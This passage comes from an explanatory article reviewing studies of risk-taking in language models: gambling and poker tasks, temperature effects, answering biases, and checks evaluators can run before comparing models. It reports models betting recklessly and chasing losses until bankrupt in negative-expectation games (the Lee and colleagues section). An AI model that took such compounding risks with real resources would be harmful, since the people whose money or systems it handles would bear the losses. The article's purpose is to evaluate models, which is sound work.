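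Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, listed every earlier choice and its outcome in each new prompt. In a card-sorting task, they also included the model's earlier reasoning to improve its performance. Human players don't get this help, since they have to remember what they were thinking.

### Sampling, temperature and standing instructions

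A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or character, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The evaluator can record the answers picked or, if the company makes the probabilities available, read them directly. Probabilities are more informative, because a model with a 51 per cent chance of answering "inflate" and one with a 99 per cent chance may both give that answer. They are less useful for models that reason at length before answering, since the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

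A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest answer. With two possible answers, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so the average number of pumps becomes

[p/(1 − p)]^(1/T)

Suppose a model is equally likely to pump at every step and averages 20 pumps at a temperature of 1. The same model would average 42 pumps at 0.8 and 400 at 0.5, where practically every balloon would burst. Real models probably become less likely to pump as the balloon grows, which would weaken the effect of temperature.

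At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely answer. A model with a constant 51 per cent chance of pumping would then pump until the balloon burst, while one with a 49 per cent chance would never pump. Coda-Forno and colleagues used this setting, and their models either took no risks or always risked everything. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version had opposite risk scores but earned the same number of points, as one would expect, because a player who never pumps and a player who bursts every balloon both earn nothing.

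Coda-Forno and colleagues took the extreme scores as a sign that the models struggled to understand risk. That may be true of these early models, but the prompt format could produce the same scores. Their example prompt lists the results of earlier balloons but not the number of pumps already made on the current one. If nothing in the prompt changed from pump to pump, a model at temperature zero could only repeat its first answer.

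Temperature doesn't always matter this much. Lee and colleagues had one model play a slot-machine game at four temperatures, and the difference between their two main conditions stayed about the same. An evaluator can't know in advance how much temperature will matter, so it is worth running the game at several temperatures, including the one the model will use when deployed.

The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can also affect a model's choices. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, told models playing poker that this was a closed research task and "not a real-money decision", so that they wouldn't refuse to play. The instruction was sensible, but it may have made the models bolder than they would be with a customer's money.

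### Who is taking the test?

In a language-model study, the respondent could be the model, a character the model has been told to play, or a single run of the game. Li and colleagues ran each of five models 120 times per task, to match 120 people. But the runs were far more alike than the people. On the Iowa Gambling Task, a fitted measure of how well players retained past outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.126 among people and at most 0.018 among runs of any one model. So 120 runs are more like one person taking the test 120 times than like 120 people.

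More runs make each model's average more precise, but they don't add models. An evaluator who tests five models to find out whether high scorers cause more harm has only five data points, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Closely related models add less information than unrelated ones. Of the 35 models in CogBench, 24 were versions of LLaMA-2 or built on it. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a regression that accounted for these families and found that open-source models took fewer risks than proprietary ones, the opposite of what they expected. This is weak evidence about open-source models in general, because there were so few separate families and scores were so often at the extremes.

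Some researchers create more respondents by assigning a model personas, such as an elderly woman or a cautious investor. The score then reflects how the model portrays such a person, which is useful for studying stereotypes but not for deciding whether to give the model access to a server. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that varied in age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to risk, and its main patterns of play didn't change. That is reassuring about GPT-4o on those tasks, but the same can't be assumed of other models.

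For an evaluator, the respondent should be the system as it will be deployed, with the same model version, system prompt and temperature. If any of these changes, the old score is for a different respondent.

### Playing for points that buy nothing

Paying people gives them a reason to choose honestly. But a model gets no pay, so its choices in a game are as hypothetical as its answers to a questionnaire, even when the points have a dollar sign in front of them.

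Asking a model whether it cares about winning doesn't show whether it does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, had four OpenAI models rate their happiness from 0 to 100 during a gambling game, and the ratings were higher after gains than after losses. A model that has learned how people write about winning would produce such ratings whether or not winning mattered to it.

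The points still affect the model's behaviour because they are part of its instructions. Telling the model to maximise its total amounts to telling it to be risk-neutral, at least if only the total counts. A low score could then reflect caution, bad arithmetic or a failure to follow instructions. Omitting the instruction leaves the purpose of the points open to interpretation. It seems best to run both versions, because comparing them shows how much the scores depend on the stated goal.

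### When the model has read about the game

Published papers describe the tasks and the best ways to play them, and these papers are probably in the training data. A model that recognises the Iowa task may know that decks C and D are the good ones before drawing a card. Random outcomes stop a model from memorising when a particular balloon will burst, but it may still remember that 64 pumps are best.

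Li and colleagues replaced the decks with treasure chests, changed the payoffs and rotated the order of the options. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, replaced the deck names with random three-letter strings and varied which string belonged to which deck, so remembering the usual names of the good decks would not help a model. A model could still recognise the general design and remember that the decks with the big wins are usually the bad ones.

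Rewording a task can also change it. When Li and colleagues rewrote the Cambridge Gambling Task, described below, as an economic or a medical decision, GPT-4o chose the likelier outcome less consistently than in the other versions. Researchers who reword a task therefore need to check that the model understands the new version.

### High scores on the Iowa task

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 Chinese students, 120 on each of three tasks. One task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, measures how players adapt when a rule changes without warning. Four of the five models made more correct matches than the students, but this task does not measure appetite for risk.

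On the Iowa task, all five models drew from the good decks more often than people did over 80 rounds, which shows that they learned well. The choice between the two good decks, C and D, is more informative about risk-taking. Both had the same average payoff, but D was more variable because its losses were rarer and larger. In the last ten rounds, Claude took 88 per cent of its cards from D, while o4-mini took 80 per cent from C. People split their choices almost evenly between the two and still took 38 per cent of their cards from the bad decks. Claude may have favoured D for its higher variance or just because its losses were less frequent.

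Zhang and colleagues gave the Iowa task to 1,763 Chinese undergraduates and three models, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. For each model, they simulated 48 participants with a prompt to reason step by step and 48 without it. Without that prompt, the two GLM models repeated the same choices regardless of results, so Zhang and colleagues excluded those runs. In the remaining data, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students did overall and about as much as the 48 most successful students.

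Again, the winnings show that the models learned which decks paid. The exclusions matter for risk scores because a model that keeps drawing from deck B would seem to prefer variance, and one that keeps drawing from deck D would seem prudent, even though neither is responding to the payoffs. A model that can't play the game has no meaningful score on it, so researchers should report how often models fail in this way.

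The two studies' results conflict on how models learn. Models retained past outcomes better than people did in Li and colleagues' analysis, but worse in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The studies used different models, prompts and equations, any of which could explain the conflict. These conflicting results are a reason not to treat a fitted parameter as a fixed property of language models.

### A bet that is both optimal and reckless

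In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour and stakes 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of their points on the guess. A right guess adds the stake to the player's points and a wrong one subtracts it. Each phase begins with 100 points and lasts eight rounds. If the commoner colour has probability p, staking a share b on it multiplies the player's points by an average of

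1 + b(2p − 1)

Since p is above one half, a larger stake gives a higher average, so the best stake by this standard is 95 per cent, even when the boxes are split six to four.

All five models nearly always picked the more common colour, so they could identify the more likely outcome. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 per cent whatever the odds and had the highest total scores. Claude staked more than 60 per cent, GPT-4o generally less than 50, and Gemini typically less than 30. The students staked about 25 per cent at six to four and more as the odds improved. Gemini was the only model to score below them.

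Staking 95 per cent every time produces a high average result but a low typical one. If each of the eight possible splits, from one red box to nine, comes up once in a phase, the average result is about 2,060 points. This average depends heavily on the 9 per cent of phases without a wrong guess, which end with about 20,900 points. The median phase has two wrong guesses and ends with 14. For the fastest typical growth, a player would stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their points, where p is the probability of guessing correctly. That is 20 per cent at six to four and 80 per cent at nine to one. The students came closer to this than the models did.

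Li and colleagues told o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to maximise their points, and the models did roughly what that requires. Their high stakes therefore fit a large appetite for risk and good calculation equally well. In people, failing to adjust the stake to the odds is associated with addiction and depression, but it would be absurd to diagnose a model on that basis when the same behaviour maximises its average score. Gemini's low stakes are better evidence of caution, since it identified the likelier colour but gave up points by betting little on it. One could test whether the high stakes came only from calculation by adding a rule that a phase counts for nothing if it ends below 50 points. A model that was only calculating should then stake much less, at least when the odds are poor.

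Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a game of 90 choices between a sure outcome and an even gamble, with 30 sessions per model. From GPT-4 onwards, each newer model gambled more often, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as 747 people who had played for a bonus. This increase may reflect better play rather than growing boldness. A player who maximised average points would gamble on 55 per cent of trials, so a model that gambled less often than that could improve its play by gambling more.

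Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the choices to try to separate the influences. Newer language models' choices were less noisy and gave less weight to losses, while their aversion to variance didn't change significantly. The extra gambling therefore seems to come partly from a changed response to losses, which a simple count of gambles would not have shown.

### Letting the model set its own bets

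Lee and colleagues used games in which betting loses money on average, so good calculation can't explain a high score. In their slot-machine game, a model starts with $100 and has a 30 per cent chance of getting back three times its bet. It loses an average of 10 cents for every dollar it bets, so the best decision is to stop at once. In one condition every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose a bet between $5 and $100. Each of six models played 3,200 games, using 32 combinations of prompts.

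In a second game, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for the two open-weight models, LLaMA and Gemma, each gamble had an average loss of 10 per cent. Some prompts told the model to set its own target for winnings. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Slot machine, fixed bet | Slot machine, chosen bet | Investment game, no target | Investment game, own target |
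|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 21 | 16 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 6 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 48 | 51 | 68 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 72 | 7 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

The first two columns exaggerate the effect of letting the model choose its bet. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, but the average fixed-bet game lasted only two to nine rounds. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the models. In some games the bet was always the maximum, and in others the model could bet any amount up to the same maximum. Bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when the model could choose, depending on the maximum.

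The researchers then varied the rules for LLaMA one at a time. It went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the stake was fixed at $70, 5 per cent when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and 85 per cent when it could choose a new stake every round. Part of the difference may be because a large compulsory stake makes the model less likely to bet at all. In a similar comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games, and Gemma in 21.

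Lee and colleagues also measured *loss chasing*, the relative increase, after a loss, in the share of its balance that a model bets. With a fixed bet, this share rose by 10 per cent on average, only because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. When the model chose its bets, the share rose by 58 per cent. A single question about whether to bet could not have revealed this, because loss chasing depends on having just lost.

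Targets didn't restrain the models. In the investment game, models raised their target during play in almost half the games with a target prompt, compared with 11 to 17 per cent of games without one. However, asking a model to set a target may amount to asking it to gamble, since it can't reach any target above $100 without betting. A model that would otherwise have stopped at once may keep playing to follow the prompt.

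Missing information explains some of the betting on the slot machine, because only a quarter of the prompts gave both the chance of winning and the payout, and a model needs both to work out that the game loses money. It can't explain the bankruptcies in the investment game, where the prompt always included the odds and payoffs. Lee and colleagues call the behaviour "addiction-like" but don't claim that models feel cravings. All six models were small or are now old, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current ones. The method of watching what a system does after it loses still applies to newer models, and it is closer to the work of an AI agent than a one-off choice is.

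### Poker with different kinds of pressure

Rong and colleagues had six newer models play Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on partly hidden cards. They took two measures of play before any shared cards appeared. *Participation* is the share of hands in which the model voluntarily puts chips in the pot, and *Proactiveness* is the share in which it raises the bet. Each model played 30 blocks of 100 hands against copies of itself, and another 30 at a table with the five other models. Rong and colleagues treated each block, not each hand, as one observation.

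When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 per cent of hands and raised in 21 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered 18 to 23 per cent and raised in 6 to 15 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. The differences between models were larger than those between blocks played by the same model. At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, while the other four didn't change significantly. A model's style of play was thus fairly repeatable within this game.

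Rong and colleagues then put the models under two kinds of pressure. First, they raised the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The slopes below are the average change in percentage points for each step up.

| Model | Participation | Proactiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
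| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | −0.12 |

Second, they cut one player's chips to 500 or 100 and left the other players' chips unchanged. Most models entered fewer hands, with the largest drop for MiMo. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips. Gemini's play barely changed under either kind of pressure.

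A one-shot question would have classed Gemini as cautious and GPT-5.4 as bold. The poker results also show that GPT-5.4 reduced its risks when the stakes rose, while Gemini played almost the same way throughout. This could matter more to an evaluator than the average level of risk, because a cautious model that ignores rising stakes may be less safe than it looks. But Gemini had little room to become more cautious, and a low, steady rate of play might also be a sound strategy.

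Skill is harder to rule out here than on the slot machine, since entering many hands can be good poker. GPT-5.4 won 31 per cent of all hands at the mixed table, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini. But a player who enters more hands will usually win more of them, and may also lose more chips in the rest. Rong and colleagues report how much each model gained in the hands it won but not how much it lost in the others, so we can't tell from these figures whether bold play helped GPT-5.4. To separate appetite for risk from skill, one would have to compare each decision with what a strong player would do with the same cards, chips and opponents.

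## Separating a model's risk preference from its answering habits

A model can look bold or cautious without weighing the risks, just because it tends to give a particular answer. Suppose a tester offers two models 20 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, always listing the sure payment as A and the gamble as B. Both models answer B 18 times, so both seem to gamble 90 per cent of the time. The tester then swaps the options, so that A is the gamble, and asks again. The first model now answers A 18 times, so it still usually gambles. The second answers B 18 times again, so it now usually takes the sure payment. Over all 40 choices, the first model gambled 36 times and the second 20 times.

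The first 20 choices couldn't have distinguished the two models. Repeating them wouldn't have helped, because a habit of answering B is as repeatable as a preference for risk. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires because some people agree with almost anything, so they include reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing indicates less of the trait. If someone agrees with both "I enjoy taking risks" and "I avoid taking risks", we learn little about their attitude to risk.

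### The equations for trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this idea to find out how much of the difference between models' test scores comes from response bias. They describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, b their response bias and ε noise. The key, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. In a lottery task, k is +1 when B is the risky option and −1 when A is. Changing the key reverses the effect of the trait but not the effect of the bias.

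Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R their average answer to the reverse items. Apart from noise, F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b, which gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and averages 4.0 on forward items and 3.6 on reverse items. Its trait is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2 and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A tester who used only forward items would have reported 4.0, which is well above the midpoint and 0.8 too high. A tester who used only reverse items would have reversed the scoring, as is usual, and reported 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which is well below the midpoint and 0.8 too low.

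The equations don't detect every habit. A model that always chose the midpoint would get a trait score of 3 and a bias score of 0, the same as a person with a moderate risk preference who read every item carefully.

### Fifty-six models and 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models tuned to follow instructions. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They treated each model as one respondent, presented each item in a new chat, and set the temperature to zero.

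Each of the 29 instruments measured one trait or one facet of a trait. Five were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, for which answers from 20,993 people served as a comparison. The other 24 came from the Basel-Berlin battery and consisted of 21 questionnaire scales and three behavioural tasks, all three involving choices between lotteries or sure amounts. When 1,507 people took the battery, their results on its different behavioural tasks had barely agreed with each other.

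Meyer and colleagues began with the personality scales, because about half of their items are reverse-keyed. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward items will have low averages on reverse items, and the correlation ρ between the two averages will be negative. If respondents differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. With enough items to average out the noise, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

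bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

Bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences in people (ρ from −0.82 to −0.69 over the five scales) and 81 to 90 per cent in the models (ρ from 0.61 to 0.81). Five models had given the same answer to every item. Without them, ρ falls to between 0.55 and 0.74, and bias still accounts for about 78 to 87 per cent.

These percentages describe the differences between models, not what makes up any one model's score. If training had given all 56 models the same strong personality, bias would still account for most of their differences. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint.

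More capable models tended to have less bias, but not reliably. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between size and bias was only −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant on any scale. The proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on two scales but was about twice as large on two others. The results on size and on the share of differences come only from the personality scales.

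### Why biased answers look reliable

The usual check on a questionnaire is internal consistency, the extent to which answers to its items correlate with each other after the tester has turned the reverse-keyed ones round. Turning an item round leaves the trait pointing the same way as before but flips the sign of the bias. Two items with the same key then have a covariance of σθ² + σb², where σθ² and σb² are the variances of trait and bias between respondents, while two items with opposite keys have a covariance of σθ² − σb². If a long questionnaire has a share p of reverse-keyed items, the average over all pairs is

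average covariance = σθ² + (1 − 2p)² × σb²

Suppose the trait contributes 0.1 to the variance of an answer, bias 0.5 and noise 0.4. With no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items is 0.6, which most testers would take as a sign of an excellent scale. The average correlation falls to 0.28 if a fifth of the items are reverse-keyed, and to 0.1 if half are.

Meyer and colleagues found something close to this when they compared all 29 instruments. The models' internal consistency correlated at −0.95 with the share of reverse-keyed items. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, and about zero on balanced instruments. In people, internal consistency correlated at only −0.41 with the share of reverse-keyed items, and balanced instruments were still reasonably consistent.

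The pattern held in ten versions of the procedure, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. In some versions, the models saw earlier items in the same chat or read the response scale in reverse order. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't separate trait from bias, because it changes all the items in the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for half the items, but nobody has tested this on their battery yet.

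Behavioural tasks fared no better than questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of reliability, was −0.52 on one task, so the choices tended to contradict each other after rescoring. The models' profiles were also less stable for risk than for personality. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice on 14 instruments, once from forward items and once from reverse items. Their index of bias averaged 0.30 for the models on personality and 0.51 on risk, compared with 0.09 for the average person. It was lower in proprietary models (0.23 over all 14 instruments) than in open-weight ones (0.48), but the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed substantially.

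The study's evidence is thinnest for behavioural tasks. Only three of the 29 instruments were tasks, and two of those had enough items keyed in each direction to be included in the comparison of profiles. In one of the two, the order of the options varied with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a model that was cautious about gains and bold about losses, as many people are, would have appeared to prefer options in a particular position. Meyer and colleagues ran BART and the CCT separately from the 29 instruments, but the models had to continue the recorded games of human players, so the results don't show how many times a model would pump on its own.

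The study also included only ten proprietary models, too few for firm conclusions about that group, and Meyer and colleagues treat those results as descriptive. They expect a higher sampling temperature to change little, but they didn't test this. On every risk instrument, they ran the proprietary models without reasoning, which matters because reasoning seems to reduce this kind of bias a great deal.

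### Position, label and strength of preference

When a tester swaps the options in a lottery, the risky option usually changes both its label and its place in the list. A model might tend to pick the option labelled B or the one listed second. A tester can separate these tendencies by varying label and position independently. The table gives the percentage of gambles that an imaginary model accepts.

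| | Gamble labelled A | Gamble labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble listed first | 60% | 80% |
| Gamble listed second | 40% | 60% |

The model accepts 60 per cent of gambles on average. It accepts a gamble 20 percentage points more often when the gamble is labelled B rather than A, and 20 points more often when the gamble is listed first rather than second. In the usual format, A always comes first, so these habits cancel out and the tester sees 60 per cent whether the gamble is listed first or second.

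Researchers disagree about which habit matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites conflicting results and concludes that the size of the bias is better established than its direction. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picking from long lists still favoured early options when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so the bias in that case came from position rather than numbering. The direction can also change with the question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) presents pairs of political statements in both orders. In one study the model favoured the second statement by 3.6 percentage points, and in another it favoured neither by much, although swapping the order changed about 9 per cent of answers in both. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's habit on one test and subtract it from the score on another. Meyer and colleagues' results support this, since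 each model's bias was fairly stable within a type of instrument but less so between questionnaires and tasks.

A habit of this kind need not mean that the model ignores the content. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation, and answer with a single letter. One of their checks offers the same investment twice, as A and as B. A model without a habit should give each letter half the probability. They score this check as

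1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

which is 1 when there is no habit and 0 when the model always gives the same letter.

To measure risk preference, they assume that a model values an investment at μ − βR, where μ is the average return, R is the average squared return and β is risk aversion. They then estimate

Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + η

where Δu is the difference between the model's internal scores for A and B, Δμ and ΔR are the differences between the two investments, and η is error. The constant α absorbs the pull of the first option, and risk aversion is −θ₂/θ₁.

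All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. They nearly always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and they ranked investments consistently. They did worst on the check with identical options and on a check that added a clearly inferior third investment. The third investment should have been irrelevant, but it changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two to the other.

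Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the instability mostly affects choices between options the model likes about equally. Suppose an answering habit makes a model choose A 2.7 times as often as B when the options are identical. If the model would otherwise choose a gamble 50 times as often as the alternative, it takes the gamble 95 per cent of the time when it is labelled B and 99 per cent when it is labelled A. If it would otherwise choose the gamble only twice as often, the figures are 43 and 84 per cent, so the label determines which option it chooses more often.

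Price lists measure the point at which a respondent is indifferent, and answering habits distort choices most at that point. This effect may explain part of the contrast with Meyer and colleagues. Many of their questionnaire items are about parties or sports, which are irrelevant to a model, so the content gives it little reason to prefer one answer.

### Which models change their answers

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. They varied the order of the options, whether they stated the odds or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and whether they requested no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. This made 324 questions per model, each repeated ten times at temperature 1. They measured order consistency as 1 minus the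 average gap between a model's choice rates in the two orders.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, gave nearly the same answers in either order and changed little between gains and losses. Conversational models changed a lot in both respects, more than people did. Among the leading systems, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff, while the correlation for conversational models was below 0.5.

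Asking for an explanation also changed the models' choices. Requesting one sentence moved most conversational models closer to choosing the option with the higher average payoff, but requesting a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. A tester who asks one model for only a letter and another for a justified answer may therefore find a difference that comes only from the prompts. Showing past payoffs instead of stating the odds had a large effect on conversational models and usually a moderate one on the leading reasoning models.

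Training in mathematical reasoning seems to cause the split, because the same split appears between open-weight models from the same family with and without such training. However, the evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles. In one pair, the average payoffs are 33 and 32.64, so even a slight answering habit could determine which gamble a model chooses.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models more thoroughly on one choice, between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a model treats as equal in value to the gamble. They then varied the order, the response format and whether they showed the model all eleven sure amounts together. They also tried 37 rewordings that kept the same content and 31 added remarks that should make no difference, such as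 a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

The table shows the largest change in the certainty equivalent, in tokens. For the rewordings, it leaves out the most extreme fifth.

| Model | Option order | Amounts together or apart | Response format | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
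| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

Opus 5 was thus the least stable of the four. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as more stable in their text, but larger figures in their table mean larger changes.) The other three changed little, far less than Meyer and colleagues' study would suggest. This could be because those three models are newer, because Mikaelson and colleagues left each provider's default reasoning setting in place, or because the gamble is easy to calculate. But Opus 5 is also a recent model and ran with default settings, so those two factors don't guarantee stability.

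### Stable answers that come from arithmetic

A model that works out the average payoff gets the same result whatever the order or wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that this is why newer models are so stable. The certainty equivalent rose over successive full-size OpenAI models, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would get the last figure if it chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but accepted a sure 10. The older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

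If that is right, the test shows which rule the model applies to simple sums, and the model may apply another rule elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues also tried realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. In three where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, prompt changes moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In three where the bad result was just a lower number, such as less revenue, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers think the models were unsure in those cases whether to maximise the number or hold back. A model can therefore pass every check on order and wording in a token game and still be easily swayed by the prompt in a business decision.

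The St Petersburg game shows the same problem with a single cautious answer. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if the first toss is heads, $4 if it takes two tosses, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the average is infinite. Yet people offer only small amounts to play.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Twenty-six named a finite amount at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at a temperature of zero, with a median of $20. On this evidence alone, the models seem about as cautious as people.

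Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its average payoff to $21. The limited game can never pay more than the original, so nobody should offer more for it. But at a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models bid the exact average. Since half the original bids were $10 or less, at least eleven models must have offered about twice as much or more for the limited game. These models probably gave a conventional answer for the original game, where the average is infinite, and calculated the average when it was finite.

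Other changes to the prompt had equally odd effects. When the player had $10,000 to spend on 100 rounds at a constant price, about half the models bid $100 a round, the most they could afford. When the player had $100 or $10,000 in total, 13 models bid nearly all of it, and only five raised their bids moderately with wealth, as Huang and colleagues would expect of people. Telling the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but left 73 patterns in the same category.

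Huang and colleagues took their idea of a human-like response from earlier research rather than giving people the same questions, so some of their classifications are debatable. For example, a person who is good at arithmetic might also bid the average in the limited game. But offering more for the worse game is inconsistent by any standard, so the original low bid wasn't evidence of a cautious disposition. Reversing the answer labels wouldn't have revealed this, because the models answered with a number.

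### Checks before comparing models

An evaluator should ask every question with the risky option in each position, equally often, and score the two halves separately. If a model takes the risky option in a share s₁ of choices when it comes first and s₂ when it comes second, the average, (s₁ + s₂)/2, estimates its preference, and half the difference, (s₂ − s₁)/2, estimates its habit of choosing by position. For the second model at the start of this section, the estimates are 50 per cent and 40 percentage points. The 50 per cent means much less here than it would for a model with no habit, because a habit this strong hides almost everything about the model's preference. The evaluator should report no score for it.

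Balloon games need the same control, with the codes for "pump" and "stop" swapped on half the balloons. A small change in the chance of pumping can double the score, so a slight bias toward one code could produce the whole gap between the evaluator's models. Averaging the scores from the two halves doesn't quite remove the bias. If the chance of pumping is constant and no balloon bursts, a model that would make 19 pumps without the bias might make 39 with one assignment of codes and about 9 with the other, an average of 24. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root gives 19, the score without the bias.

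An evaluator can quickly check for an answering habit by offering the model two identical options, and can check whether the model is attending to the payoffs by offering an option that is worse in every respect, like the limited St Petersburg game. The evaluator should also vary the odds and stakes, because a model that seems cautious may be following a rule that leads to risky choices in other gambles.

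The evaluator should use several wordings and response formats, and compare the spread of each model's scores with the gap between models. In one version of the token game, Mikaelson and colleagues estimated certainty equivalents of 9.10 for Opus 5 and 9.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap of 0.40 is less than half the 0.95 shift in Opus 5's estimate when only the order changed, so an evaluator who used a single order could have missed the gap or found one twice as large.

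All models should get the same prompts, with reasoning on or off to match how they will be used. These checks are needed even if the models rank the same across tasks, because a fixed answering habit would produce the same ranking wherever the risky option has the same label.

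## Checking whether risk-taking carries over between tasks and self-descriptions

Even after ruling out answering habits, an evaluator knows only how a model behaves in one game. That behaviour can help predict how the model will use commands on a server only if its willingness to take risks carries over to other tasks. If a model has a general tendency to take risks, it should keep roughly the same rank among models from one task to the next, and anything that makes it take more risks in one task should do the same in the others.

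It is worth doing both checks, because either can mislead by itself. Answering habits can keep ranks the same across tasks, and a change may carry over only because large numbers happen to be scored as risky in both tasks.

Evaluators can apply the same checks to a model's descriptions of itself. If these changed along with the model's behaviour, an evaluator could ask a few questions instead of running a battery of games. In people, self-reports and behavioural tasks are only weakly correlated, so there is no strong reason to expect a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour.

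### Drones, patients and portfolios

The best evidence for a general tendency to take risks comes from *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, in which Sun and colleagues gave three tasks to six models and 100 people.

- In the drone task, the player steers a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rates how dangerous the environment was. Moving up or down in the wind counts as cautious, and pressing on towards the goal counts as risky.
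- In the triage task, the player watches a patient's vital signs, rates the patient's risk and assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). A higher number counts as taking more risk.
- In the investment task, the player sees recent price changes for three assets, rates the risk of the market and divides money among them. A larger share in the most volatile asset counts as taking more risk.

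A nurse who leaves a patient waiting may have missed the signs of danger, or may have seen them and accepted the risk. Sun and colleagues wanted to measure only the second. They therefore recorded each player's danger rating, from 0 to 100, as well as the decision, which they sorted into five categories from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). For each model in each task, they fitted an ordered logistic regression:

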